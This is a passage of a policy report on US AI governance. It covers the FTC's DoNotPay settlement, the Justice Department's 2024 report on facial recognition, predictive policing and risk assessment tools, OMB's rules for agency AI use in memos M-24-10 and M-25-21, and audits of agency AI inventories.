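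The order regulates what DoNotPay says about its product but sets no minimum quality for its legal help. The company could sell the same weak letters without violating the order if it honestly described its chatbot as an untested letter generator. The order also does not bind competitors. The FTC can sometimes seek fines from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already found deceptive in another company's case, but the FTC Act excludes findings from a settlement like this one. The FTC would have to start a new case to act against another "robot lawyer".

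Biden's AI order probably had little to do with the case. It only encouraged the FTC to act, and the earliest screenshots in the complaint date from March 2023, seven months before he signed it. The settlement also added little or nothing to the regulation counts. The Federal Register published the proposed settlement as a "Notice", as Justia's *Federal Trade Commission September 30, 2024* (2024) shows, while the examples in Stanford HAI's later editions are all rules and executive orders.

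The FTC's case against DoNotPay had support from both parties, so its approach may outlast the EEOC's guidance. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the action against the company for "deceptively marketing" its AI system. Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chair in January 2025. Ferguson had voted against the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing service, and the FTC later set aside its order in that case. But the FTC had accused Rytr of helping customers deceive others, whereas it accused DoNotPay of deceiving its own customers.

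In November 2021, before the FTC acted, the State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay for practicing law without a license. Two months later, its chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer, but the company continued to do so. The bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, and DoNotPay replied the same day that it had removed the claim from its website and social media. The FTC found the claim still on TikTok that August and in both major app stores that November.

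## AI in policing, sentencing and prosecution

Biden's AI executive order gave the Attorney General several tasks related to criminal justice. The main result was a December 2024 Justice Department report. It recommended limits on facial recognition, predictive policing, forensic software and risk assessment tools, but the recommendations were not binding on police departments or courts.

### What section 7.1 asked for

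Section 7.1 of the order began with measures against discrimination. It required the Attorney General to help other agencies enforce existing civil rights laws in cases involving AI, and to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days. It banned nothing new, and the Attorney General only had to "consider" training state and local prosecutors to bring such cases.

The Attorney General had 365 days to report to the President on AI in criminal justice. Biden listed eight uses: sentencing, parole and probation, bail and pretrial detention, risk assessments, police surveillance, predictive policing, prison management, and forensic analysis. The report had to identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate, and recommend safeguards and "appropriate use limits".

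The section also required officials to share advice on recruiting engineers and data scientists into law enforcement. The Attorney General had to review the government's capacity to investigate officers who use AI to violate people's rights, which can be a federal crime.

The Department of Justice sent the President a first version of its report on October 29, 2024, the deadline, and finished the full text, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), on December 3. Officials held six roundtables, invited public comments and relied on published research rather than new tests. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights* (Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues, 2024), submitted by seven scholars of law, statistics and related fields, commented on the rights of people accused of crimes.

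Most of the systems the department examined are much simpler than a chatbot. Its definition of AI includes ordinary statistical models, no matter how few variables they have, and it wrote that such models still made up most of the AI in criminal justice.

### Facial recognition

Police mostly use facial recognition to identify people in photos or videos. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for each photo in a database, and returns the closest candidates. According to the Department of Justice, the FBI's system holds more than 67 million arrest photos and can also return results from 17 state agencies.

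The software has improved quickly. In a 2017 test by NIST, the best program missed 22 percent of the people it should have found, at a setting that allowed one false match per 1,000 searches. By 2024, programs commonly missed fewer than 1 percent, although at a looser setting of three false matches per 1,000. At that rate, if police ran 10,000 searches for people who were not in the database, about 30 would produce a false match.

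NIST mostly tests facial recognition systems with clear photos of people facing the camera. A detective may have only a dim still from a ceiling camera, so the department warned that the test results may not apply to real investigations. Many systems also produce more false matches for Black, Native American and Asian American people, though some developers have made significant progress in reducing this disparity in the past five years.

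The department cited seven publicly reported cases in which police arrested the wrong person after using facial recognition. Almost all of those arrested were Black. These cases do not give an error rate, because there is no comprehensive national data on how often police use the software. The number of mistaken arrests is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that police used facial recognition.

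In one of the best-known cases, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's camera to an old driver's license photo of Williams. Police then put a photo of him in a lineup, and a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video picked it out. The lineup did not independently confirm the match, because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness relying on the same video was likely to make the same mistake.

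The department recommended that police treat a match as a lead and not arrest anyone on a match alone. It said a trained examiner, ideally from outside the investigating team, should review the candidates, perhaps without seeing the software's scores, so that a high score does not sway their judgment. It also said police should set minimum standards for image quality, log every search, and never search for people solely because they attended a protest.

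### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts likely crime locations, offenders or victims. The Department of Justice reported that about 90 percent of police departments used some form of "hot spots" policing by 2008. Its research institute ran a forecasting contest in 2016 with crime data from Portland, Oregon, in which simple models were about as accurate as sophisticated ones. The department concluded that the choice of software may matter less than what police do with the forecast. A city could respond to a forecast by sending more officers, fixing the street lighting or sending social workers.

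The department worried most about the data. Victims reported only 41.5 percent of violent crimes and 31.8 percent of property crimes to the police in 2022, and police records also reflect where officers chose to look. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 drug offenses a month. Police record 10 in the first, which they patrol lightly, and 30 in the second, which they patrol heavily. Software trained on these records will treat drug crime as three times as common in the second neighborhood. If commanders then move patrols there, the next month's records might show 5 offenses in the first and 40 in the second, a ratio of eight to one, even though residents' behavior has not changed.

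To break this loop, the department suggested leaving out data from police responses to earlier forecasts. It also recommended outside audits and told police to track complaints, stops, use of force and public trust as well as crime rates. It did not call for a ban on either kind of forecasting, though it noted that many programs that scored individuals, including Chicago's, had ended by 2020 amid concerns about bias and effectiveness.

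### Forensic software

Forensic laboratories used AI less widely, partly because courts set standards for scientific evidence. The main exception was software that produces a likelihood ratio for DNA samples that are damaged or contain several people's DNA. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA data are 1,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. It does not mean the odds of guilt are 1,000 to one, because the defendant may have an alibi or may have left the DNA on another day.

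The Department of Justice pointed out that two programs can give different ratios for the same sample because they use different assumptions. It recommended that laboratories test software on data its developers did not use to build it, prefer models that people can interpret, and avoid licenses that keep outside experts from checking the product. A qualified examiner should form the conclusion and never base it on the software's output alone.

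### Risk assessment tools

Risk assessment tools are probably the AI that affects the most defendants. Every state appears to use them in some form, and judges, prison officials and probation officers consult the results. Simple tools add up points for factors such as age and past convictions, while others weight the factors statistically. Cut-offs then convert the score into a label such as "high risk". Two nearly identical people can get different labels if their scores fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, so the Department of Justice recommended giving judges more information than the label.

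The department found that well-designed tools can predict better than human judgment alone, but their predictions are still far from certain. In a California evaluation of several pretrial tools, only between a sixth and a quarter of the people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offense.

Tools also work less well outside the place and purpose they were developed for. Minnesota's prison department found that its own tool outperformed a national one, yet many jurisdictions use tools that nobody has recently tested on the local population. Prisons often assign housing using tools that predict crime after release rather than violence in prison.

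The department recommended that defendants get notice of a tool, an explanation of how officials use it, and a chance to correct mistakes in the data. It also advised agencies not to use a tool if trade secrecy hides how it makes predictions.

### How a calibrated tool can produce unequal errors

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants and about 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is also correct.

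Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. It is equally well calibrated for both, meaning that people with the same label are equally likely to be arrested again, whichever group they are in.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High risk, with a new arrest | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Labeled low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Low risk, with a new arrest | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
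| Everyone with no new arrest | 600 | 720 |
| No new arrest, but labeled high risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

The last row gives the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had labeled high risk. It is three times as high in group A as in group B. People who did have a new arrest were more often labeled low risk in group B (160 of 280, or 57 percent) than in group A (100 of 400, or 25 percent).

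The difference comes from how common new arrests are in each group: 40 percent in group A and 28 percent in group B. Call this share p. Let v be the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right, and s the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labeled high risk. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

For group A, this is 0.40/0.60 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.75, or 33 percent. For group B, it is 0.28/0.72 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.43, or 11 percent. Even if the tool identified 75 percent of future arrests in both groups, group B's rate would rise only to 19 percent. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose work the department cited, used this relationship to show that a tool can equalize all of these measures only if the two groups have the same arrest rate or the tool makes no false accusations.

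Calibration matters to a judge, who wants a label to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate. A court could equalize the groups' false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but the label would then mean something different for each group, and treating defendants differently by race would raise a serious constitutional problem. The arrest figures may also be skewed, because heavier policing of group A would produce more arrests for the same behavior.

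The choice between these measures matters for PATTERN, the tool the federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners rated minimum or low risk can generally use credits they earn in prison programs to move to home confinement or supervised release sooner. A false positive can therefore keep somebody in prison longer. Ratings can change, and a 2022 review found that prisoners often changed risk levels for reasons other than getting older.

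The act requires the Attorney General to check every year whether prisoners with the same rating reoffend at different rates in different demographic groups. This tests calibration, so a tool like the one in the table would pass. Because PATTERN is based on a statute, revoking Biden's orders changed neither the tool nor the yearly check.

### Which recommendations were binding

The Department of Justice called its report "non-binding" in a disclaimer on the last page and wrote that it creates no legal right or defense. A defendant could quote the report to a judge as informed opinion, but could not overturn a sentence just because a county had ignored its advice on secret tools.

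Other federal rules required federal officers to follow some of the same practices. An OMB memorandum from March 2024, M-24-10, required federal agencies to test and monitor their facial recognition systems. The Justice Department's interim policy of December 2023 prohibited its staff from treating a match as the sole proof of identity. Neither document covered city police departments or county courts.

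The department urged federal agencies that give out grants to require testing and other safeguards whenever the money pays for facial recognition. This would have made some of the advice binding on local police departments that accepted the money, but only once each agency wrote the requirements into its grants.

### The Justice Department after January 2025

*Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked both Biden's AI order and Executive Order 14074, his 2022 order on policing. In the policing order, Biden had commissioned a National Academies study of facial recognition and directed several agencies to work together on biometric and predictive tools. The Justice Department wrote its chapter on predictive policing partly to satisfy that order. After the revocation, the agencies no longer had instructions to work together.

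The policing order had also created a database of disciplinary records for nearly 150,000 federal officers. It was inactive by January 24, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14148 Rescinds Executive Order That Established a Database*. The database did not use AI, but it shut down within days of the order's rescission because it needed officials to keep running it. The AI report outlasted the order, and after the change of administration the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organization, published a guide to the report's main points, *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice*.

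Civil rights enforcement changed more. Trump's April 2025 instruction to give low priority to cases about unequal results applied to the Justice Department too. In December 2025 the department also removed rules that had barred its grant recipients, including many police departments, from unjustified practices with discriminatory effects. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but intent is hard to prove when a software error causes the discrimination.

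The Department of Justice listed 315 AI uses for 2025, about 31 percent more than the year before, and law enforcement accounted for about 62 percent of those in operation, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The FBI's total rose from 19 to 50. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that the department acknowledged the list was incomplete because it had withheld some information. The department's *AI Inventory* page cited Biden's order as a reason for publishing these lists, but Congress had separately required them in a 2022 statute, so they continued after the order was revoked.

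Nine of the FBI's uses were "high-impact", the federal category that requires extra safeguards. They include facial recognition and software that helps investigators narrow down suspects. FedScoop reported that all nine were already in operation but none had completed a required risk step. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the safeguards, so unfinished work in the 2025 list was not necessarily a violation. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* criticized the FBI for publishing too little about how the systems could fail.

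Federal prosecutors also have a high-impact tool. Since June 2025, the office that supports U.S. attorneys has used generative AI from Palantir, a data analytics company, to combine and analyze case information, according to FedScoop. If a summary from such a tool omitted a witness statement that helped the defense, a busy prosecutor might never notice it. The Constitution would still require the prosecutor to disclose the statement if it could affect the outcome, whether a person or a program had overlooked it.

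The Department of Justice's policy on facial recognition was still unsettled when Biden left office. In its October 2024 compliance plan, the department wrote that it was working on a final version that would incorporate M-24-10, a memo from the Office of Management and Budget. The office replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI.

### Would federal safeguards slow useful tools?

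Suspects cannot choose the software that police use to identify them. They may not know about it, and a mistake can put them in jail. These are the main reasons to require safeguards rather than leave them to each police department. Federal safeguards are also more practical, because NIST already evaluates hundreds of facial recognition programs, which a small department cannot do, and the FBI's system returns results across state lines.

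Critics of these safeguards argue that delay also hurts people. Investigators use facial recognition to find abducted children and identify trafficking victims. A good risk assessment tool could help a judge release defendants who would otherwise wait in jail, so a county that spends two years on approvals may keep people locked up because of less accurate human guesses. Small agencies also have little money for audits, and the Department of Justice conceded that some could not follow every recommendation as written. The Trump administration made the objection more generally in its AI Action Plan, warning against smothering AI "in bureaucracy at this early stage".

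The burden varies greatly by safeguard. Requiring other evidence before an arrest does not delay a facial recognition search, and it would probably have prevented Robert Williams's arrest. Keeping a log of searches is also inexpensive. Testing a risk assessment tool on local defendants takes money, data and time, so the objection is a serious one for a rural county. The department offered a partial answer for facial recognition, which was that a small police force could rely on another agency's tests if that agency used the software in similar conditions. There is a strong case for requiring the inexpensive safeguards everywhere, while the expensive ones make more sense for large agencies and for tools that can keep people in custody.

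### What governs state and local police

No federal statute governs police use of AI, so state and local officers answer to the Constitution, state law, local ordinances and their own departments' policies. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, even when software produced the lead, and people can sue local officers who violate it. Williams brought such a suit, and under the 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone, or on a lineup that follows a match without other evidence. The rule closely resembles the Justice Department's advice, but the settlement makes it binding on Detroit.

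State courts have set some limits on AI in sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores even though the developer kept its formula secret. The court required written warnings about the tool's limitations and held that a score may not determine the sentence. The department later advised agencies to avoid this kind of tool, but Wisconsin judges can still use it.

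Rules on facial recognition vary even more. The Department of Justice found that, as of late 2024, some places prohibited police from using it and others had no specific rule. Where police could use it, some departments left the decision to the investigator, while others required reasonable suspicion or probable cause. A 2024 Maryland law limits the technology mainly to serious crimes and bars police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause.

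Some newer rules cover generative AI. Since January 2026, California has required police who use AI to write an official report to disclose it and keep the first draft. A defense lawyer can then compare the AI draft with the report the officer signed.

The federal government can still influence these rules through funding. In 2024, the department suggested that grantmakers require safeguards. In the 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration instead recommended limiting AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the funding less effective. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Analyzing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* pointed out that the plan does not define effectiveness. An official could decide that a state's testing requirement makes a facial recognition grant less effective because it delays the purchase, or more effective because it keeps police from buying software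 that does not work.

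## Rules for the federal government's own use of AI

The White House can tell federal agencies directly how to use their software, but it has limited influence over county police. Section 10.1 of President Biden's 2023 executive order, published in the Federal Register, gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to write rules for agencies' own use of AI. OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, or M-24-10, on the last permitted day, March 28, 2024. It replaced that memo with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. The new memo kept most of the internal management duties but dropped the requirement that agencies tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

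### How section 10.1 became binding on agencies

Biden asked OMB to require a chief AI officer at each agency, public reporting, and minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. He suggested six safeguards drawn from two voluntary documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST risk framework. Agencies would consult the public, check data quality, look for and reduce discrimination, disclose their use of AI, monitor their systems, and let people who received an adverse decision ask for human consideration and a remedy. OMB made versions of all six safeguards compulsory for agencies.

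Under M-24-10, each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer to coordinate its use of AI, manage the risks and maintain an inventory of uses. The largest agencies also had to set up a governance board of senior officials. By December 1, 2024, every agency had to apply the safeguards to its rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI or stop using that AI, unless the agency had an extension or a waiver.

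OMB also based M-24-10 on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The memo therefore had a legal basis apart from Biden's order, and it remained in place for ten weeks after the order's revocation, until OMB replaced it. GAO, Congress's audit office, had recommended that OMB issue the guidance that federal law already required. Under the 2020 act, agencies must keep publishing compliance plans every two years until 2036.

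Both memos cover AI that contractors run on an agency's behalf, but neither covers national security systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the safeguards. This exemption matters at the Justice Department, whose inspector general noted that the FBI and an office of the Drug Enforcement Administration belong to the intelligence community. By statute, however, only the FBI's intelligence elements belong to it, so the safeguards should still apply when agents use AI to investigate an ordinary bank robbery.

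M-24-10 did not require agencies to make recipients of federal money, such as local police departments with federal grants, follow the same safeguards, although OMB encouraged agencies to consider doing so.

### The two definitions

M-24-10 had separate categories for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. M-25-21 combines them into one category, high-impact AI. The table compares the wording of the rights-impacting and high-impact categories.

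| Part of the definition | Rights-impacting AI (2024) | High-impact AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the output | "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" | "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" |
| Whom the decision concerns | "a specific individual or entity" | No such limit |
| Kind of effect | "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" | "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" |
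| Effect on rights | "Civil rights, civil liberties, or privacy", with examples such as voting, excessive punishment and unlawful surveillance | "civil rights, civil liberties, or privacy", without examples |
| Effect on opportunities | "Equal opportunities", including equitable access to programs "where civil rights and equal opportunity protections apply" | Access to "education, housing, insurance, credit, employment, and other programs" |
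| Effect on services | "Access to or the ability to apply for critical government resources or services" | Access to "critical government resources or services" |
| Other effects | Separate safety-impacting category | Health and safety, critical infrastructure, public safety, and strategic assets or resources |

The central test hardly changed. In both years OMB used the phrase "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have more than one, but did not define it. The 2025 definition is broader in one way, because the decision no longer has to concern a specific person, so it more easily covers a forecast used to send more patrols to a neighborhood.

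OMB also kept its definition of AI. No system is too simple to count, but software that only follows rules written by people is not AI. A risk assessment tool is therefore covered if its weights came from a statistical analysis of past cases, but a checklist whose points a committee chose may not be, even if a high score has the same consequences for a prisoner.

### Which legal uses OMB presumes to be covered

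Each memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be covered. The lists overlap heavily in law enforcement.

| Area | Listed in M-24-10 | Listed in M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing and release | Sentencing, parole, probation, supervised release, bail and pretrial detention; predicting reoffending | The same |
| Investigations | Identifying suspects, forecasting crime, biometric identification, tracking vehicles or people, monitoring social media | The same |
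| Forensic work | Analysis of criminal evidence in general, and forensic genetics | Digital forensics |
| Other police and prison uses | Predicting victims, detecting gunshots, sketching faces, monitoring prisons | Detecting weapons or violent activity |
| Immigration | Risk assessments, border access through biometrics or online monitoring, location monitoring, migration forecasts | Risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or permission to stay |
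| Benefits | Eligibility, revocation, fraud detection, penalties | Applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection, penalties |

The 2024 list clearly covered software that interprets mixed DNA samples, as a way of analyzing criminal evidence. The 2025 list does not mention it. An agency could still classify the software as high-impact under the general definition, or because it helps identify suspects, but the agency would have to make that judgment itself.

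The presumption has also become weaker. Under M-24-10, it applied whenever AI would "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. Under M-25-21, it applies only when AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category. This is nearly circular, because an agency must resolve the hardest part of the definition before it can apply the presumption. In 2024, officials had to presume that a tool that strongly influenced parole decisions was covered. Today, they could conclude that the tool's output is only one factor among many and that the presumption doesn't apply. An OMB footnote supports this reading by explaining that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without meeting the definition.

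Agencies can also rebut the presumption more easily. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use was not rights-impacting. The officer needed a written risk assessment of that particular system and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another "appropriate agency official" can make the decision by sending the chief AI officer written documentation, which OMB can request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

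### The safeguards OMB kept and dropped

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, remedies or appeals, and feedback from users and the public. The table compares them with the 2024 requirements for rights-impacting AI.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test in real-world conditions | Test before use, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
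| Impact assessment | Document purpose, benefits, risks and data quality | Similar, plus costs and a signature from the official who accepts the risk |
| Independent review | Required | Required as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful disparities | Assess possible unlawful discrimination and monitor for civil rights violations |
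| Public input | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to individuals | Required for adverse decisions, with exceptions | Not required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required where practicable, but not for criminal investigations | Not required, except where possible in pilots |

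The loss of notice weakens the right to appeal. Suppose fraud-detection software confuses a benefit recipient with someone who has the same name and a larger bank account, and the agency stops the payments. M-24-10 required the agency to tell the recipient that AI had contributed to the decision, and how to contact the agency and appeal. Under M-25-21, the recipient should still have access to human review, but the agency does not have to mention the software. The recipient might send in more pay slips without learning about the mistaken match.

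The right to notice still had limits in 2024. OMB accepted that immediate notice could be inappropriate during a criminal investigation and suggested that disclosure might come later, such as before a defendant's trial.

The change to the discrimination rules is harder for outsiders to see. Agencies previously had to measure whether a rights-impacting system was less accurate for some groups, whether or not the difference was illegal. M-25-21 requires them to look for unlawful discrimination, but they could do so without comparing error rates. An agency that didn't compare them might not find out, for example, if its facial recognition software produced more false matches for Black suspects.

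### Deadlines, pilots and waivers

Agencies had about eight months to adopt the safeguards in M-24-10, and could ask OMB for up to another year for a particular use. M-25-21 gave them 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to meet its own requirements. The 2024 safeguards were therefore compulsory for only about four months before OMB withdrew them. An agency that was already using a facial recognition system in March 2024 had more than two years before it had to meet the 2025 requirements, and the 2024 safeguards applied for only those four months of that time.

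M-25-21 also exempts pilot programs. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must approve and track it. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must apply the other safeguards where practicable. But OMB did not set a maximum size or length, so a six-month pilot at one busy benefits office could affect thousands of people.

The waiver rules are almost the same in both memos. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must tell OMB within 30 days, and must review the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

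### How much of the 2023 design survived

M-25-21 largely keeps three of the six safeguards that Biden suggested in section 10.1: checks on data quality, monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. It weakens two, public consultation and protection against discrimination, and drops the general requirement of notice. The full text, in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), keeps chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories, but the officers' first listed duty is now to promote AI innovation and adoption.

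Brookings described the 2025 memos as continuity. Agency managers would probably agree, since they must still do much of the same paperwork and testing. More has changed for people affected by an agency's decisions, because the memos dropped the safeguards those people were most likely to see, which were notice and the option of a human alternative.

One reasonable argument for the shorter list is that agencies have limited staff, and protections they carry out may help people more than a longer set they ignore. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to match their precautions to the risk and avoid unnecessary burdens. But notice is one of the easier safeguards to provide, since an agency that already sends a denial letter could add a sentence about the software. Limited staff is a better argument against extensive consultation than against notice.

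### Three tests of "a principal basis"

Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact now depends largely on how officials interpret "a principal basis", and at least one influential agency reads the phrase narrowly. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet M-25-21 lists "pre-employment screening" among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The two positions are compatible only if the software's evaluation is not a principal basis for choosing whom to hire. That would be hard to maintain for an employer that received 2,000 applications and had time to read only the 50 that software selected.

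The same problem arises in legal work.

A federal prosecutor with 40,000 emails in a fraud case might ask a chatbot to summarize the most important ones. If the prosecutor uses the summary to find emails and reads the originals before deciding whom to charge, the summary is a search aid and probably not a principal basis for the decision, but it almost certainly is a principal basis if the prosecutor charges someone after reading only the summary.

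The emails that the chatbot leaves out are the harder problem, because the prosecutor may never open them. OMB's M-25-21 says AI can create risks when it "silently declines to take an action". If nobody reads the omitted emails, the chatbot effectively determines what the prosecutor will consider, and the office should treat it as high-impact. The office could then test the chatbot on closed cases by checking how many statements known to help the defense appear in its summaries.

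The Justice Department seems to accept that AI tools for legal work can be high-impact. It gives that label to the case-information tool that U.S. attorneys use and to a Civil Division project to summarize expert reports and depositions. The department was less definite about electronic litigation software in its notes on the 2024 inventory. It wrote that lawyers used this software in rights-impacting contexts but that the AI features varied too much for a single answer, and it began work on a department-wide policy.

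Suppose an office receives 1,000 appeals and decides 100 a month. Software that ranks them determines whether a person waits one month or ten. Software that sorts them only by filing date is not AI, because it follows a rule that people wrote. But if it predicts which appeals are likely to succeed and puts those first, its output is a principal basis for deciding who waits.

The wait has a "material" effect in some cases, such as when someone is in immigration detention or has lost a disability payment. The effect is greater if staff spend less time on appeals with low scores, because the ranking could then influence who wins. The benefits category in M-25-21 covers the "adjudication" of requests, which fits this tool fairly well. The immigration category fits less well because it covers risk assessments, and a prediction that an appeal will succeed is not clearly one. An immigration office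 should still classify the tool as high-impact under the general definition if a low ranking can keep someone detained for months.

Immigration courts, whose 2025 AI policy applies M-25-21 to their staff, would also have to answer this question. The policy preserves each adjudicator's independent judgment, but that does not exempt a ranking tool from the high-impact category, because OMB specified that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. A judge who decides every appeal personally may still see them in an order set by the software.

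A risk score used in release decisions is the clearest of the three cases, because both memos list recidivism, parole, bail and supervised release. A federal prisoner's PATTERN rating generally determines whether earned credits can lead to earlier release, so it is a principal basis for a decision with a legal effect, even if an official signs the form.

A judge's use of a score is harder to classify because the judge may also consider the charges, the defendant's history and the lawyers' arguments, though the score could still be one of several principal bases for the decision. Federal courts do not have to classify it, however, because the memos apply only to the executive branch. Federal pretrial services officers, who advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial, work for the judiciary. They therefore do not have to follow M-25-21 when they score defendants, although the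 Bureau of Prisons must follow it when it scores prisoners.

### What the Justice Department's inventory shows

Agencies must list their AI uses every year under an executive order from Trump's first term, the 2022 statute and M-25-21, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The Justice Department's latest inventory, for 2025, has 315 entries, of which 114 (36 percent) are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. MeriTalk reported that 188 were active, so many of the others were still in development or testing.

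Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counted 170 entries that support law enforcement, or 54 percent. The share was 36 percent at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement.

The Justice Department's Civil Division, which represents the government in lawsuits, went from one use of AI in 2024 to 17 in 2025. Seven of the 17 are high-impact, and their purposes include reducing the backlog at the office that defends the government in immigration cases. The division is also exploring software to detect AI-generated evidence from opposing parties, a use the department does not consider high-impact.

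In prisons, a tool called BRAVO predicts misconduct by new arrivals and helps set their security level. The inventory also describes PATTERN as "agentic" AI in use since July 2025, but both details are odd because PATTERN is a scoring tool that researchers had already reviewed by 2022. Similarly, FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reports that the FBI's three facial recognition entries all have 2025 start dates, although the bureau had reportedly used the technology for years.

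Growth in the inventory is therefore a poor measure of growth in AI use. The department listed 241 uses in 2024, 1,507 percent more than in 2023, which implies a 2023 total of 15, though FedScoop gave it as four. Either way, much of the increase probably came from better reporting, since all 42 of the department's components answered the 2024 request. The total is likely to rise again. The FBI listed 50 uses for 2025, but FedScoop reported that its chief AI officer said in August 2026 that it had 139 approved uses.

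### What audits and reporters found about compliance

When the April 2026 deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. But the Justice Department and DHS, whose software can contribute to an arrest or deportation, had not published updates. Justice had also omitted information about its safeguards from two successive inventories, according to Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

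Some agencies avoided the safeguards by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two AI assistants at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency with a records system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. Formal waivers, which require a written justification, were rare. FedScoop had earlier found that some agencies were more thorough than others in deciding what counted as high-impact, so similar tools may be classified differently.

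The audits mostly examined paperwork. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's inventory contained the required information, but the entries included little about how well immigration enforcement tools worked. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) were more critical, arguing in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. An agency can complete its inventory without telling the public how often its software identifies the wrong person, which is a serious gap for Mobile Fortify, a DHS app that agents use to photograph people and check their faces against a database.

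According to FedScoop, GAO also found that the Small Business Administration did not comply with the inventory law until spring 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021. The agency had told auditors that all 21 uses on an internal 2024 list had ended, been paused or never started by March 2025.

OMB's guidance is part of the problem. In a 2026 audit, GAO warned that without further direction from OMB, agencies' use of AI was more likely to expose sensitive data. A panel of experts had identified ten privacy challenges, and OMB's guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed the other eight, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. For example, OMB had not clearly explained how agencies should evaluate and audit their AI systems.

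## Rules for lawyers who use AI

OMB's memos do not cover private lawyers, whose rules on AI come mostly from judges and bar associations. Judges have used existing powers to punish fabricated citations, and bar associations have applied long-standing professional duties to the use of AI. President Biden's 2023 order played almost no part in making these rules, and the main exception is guidance from the Patent and Trademark Office.

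### Mata v. Avianca

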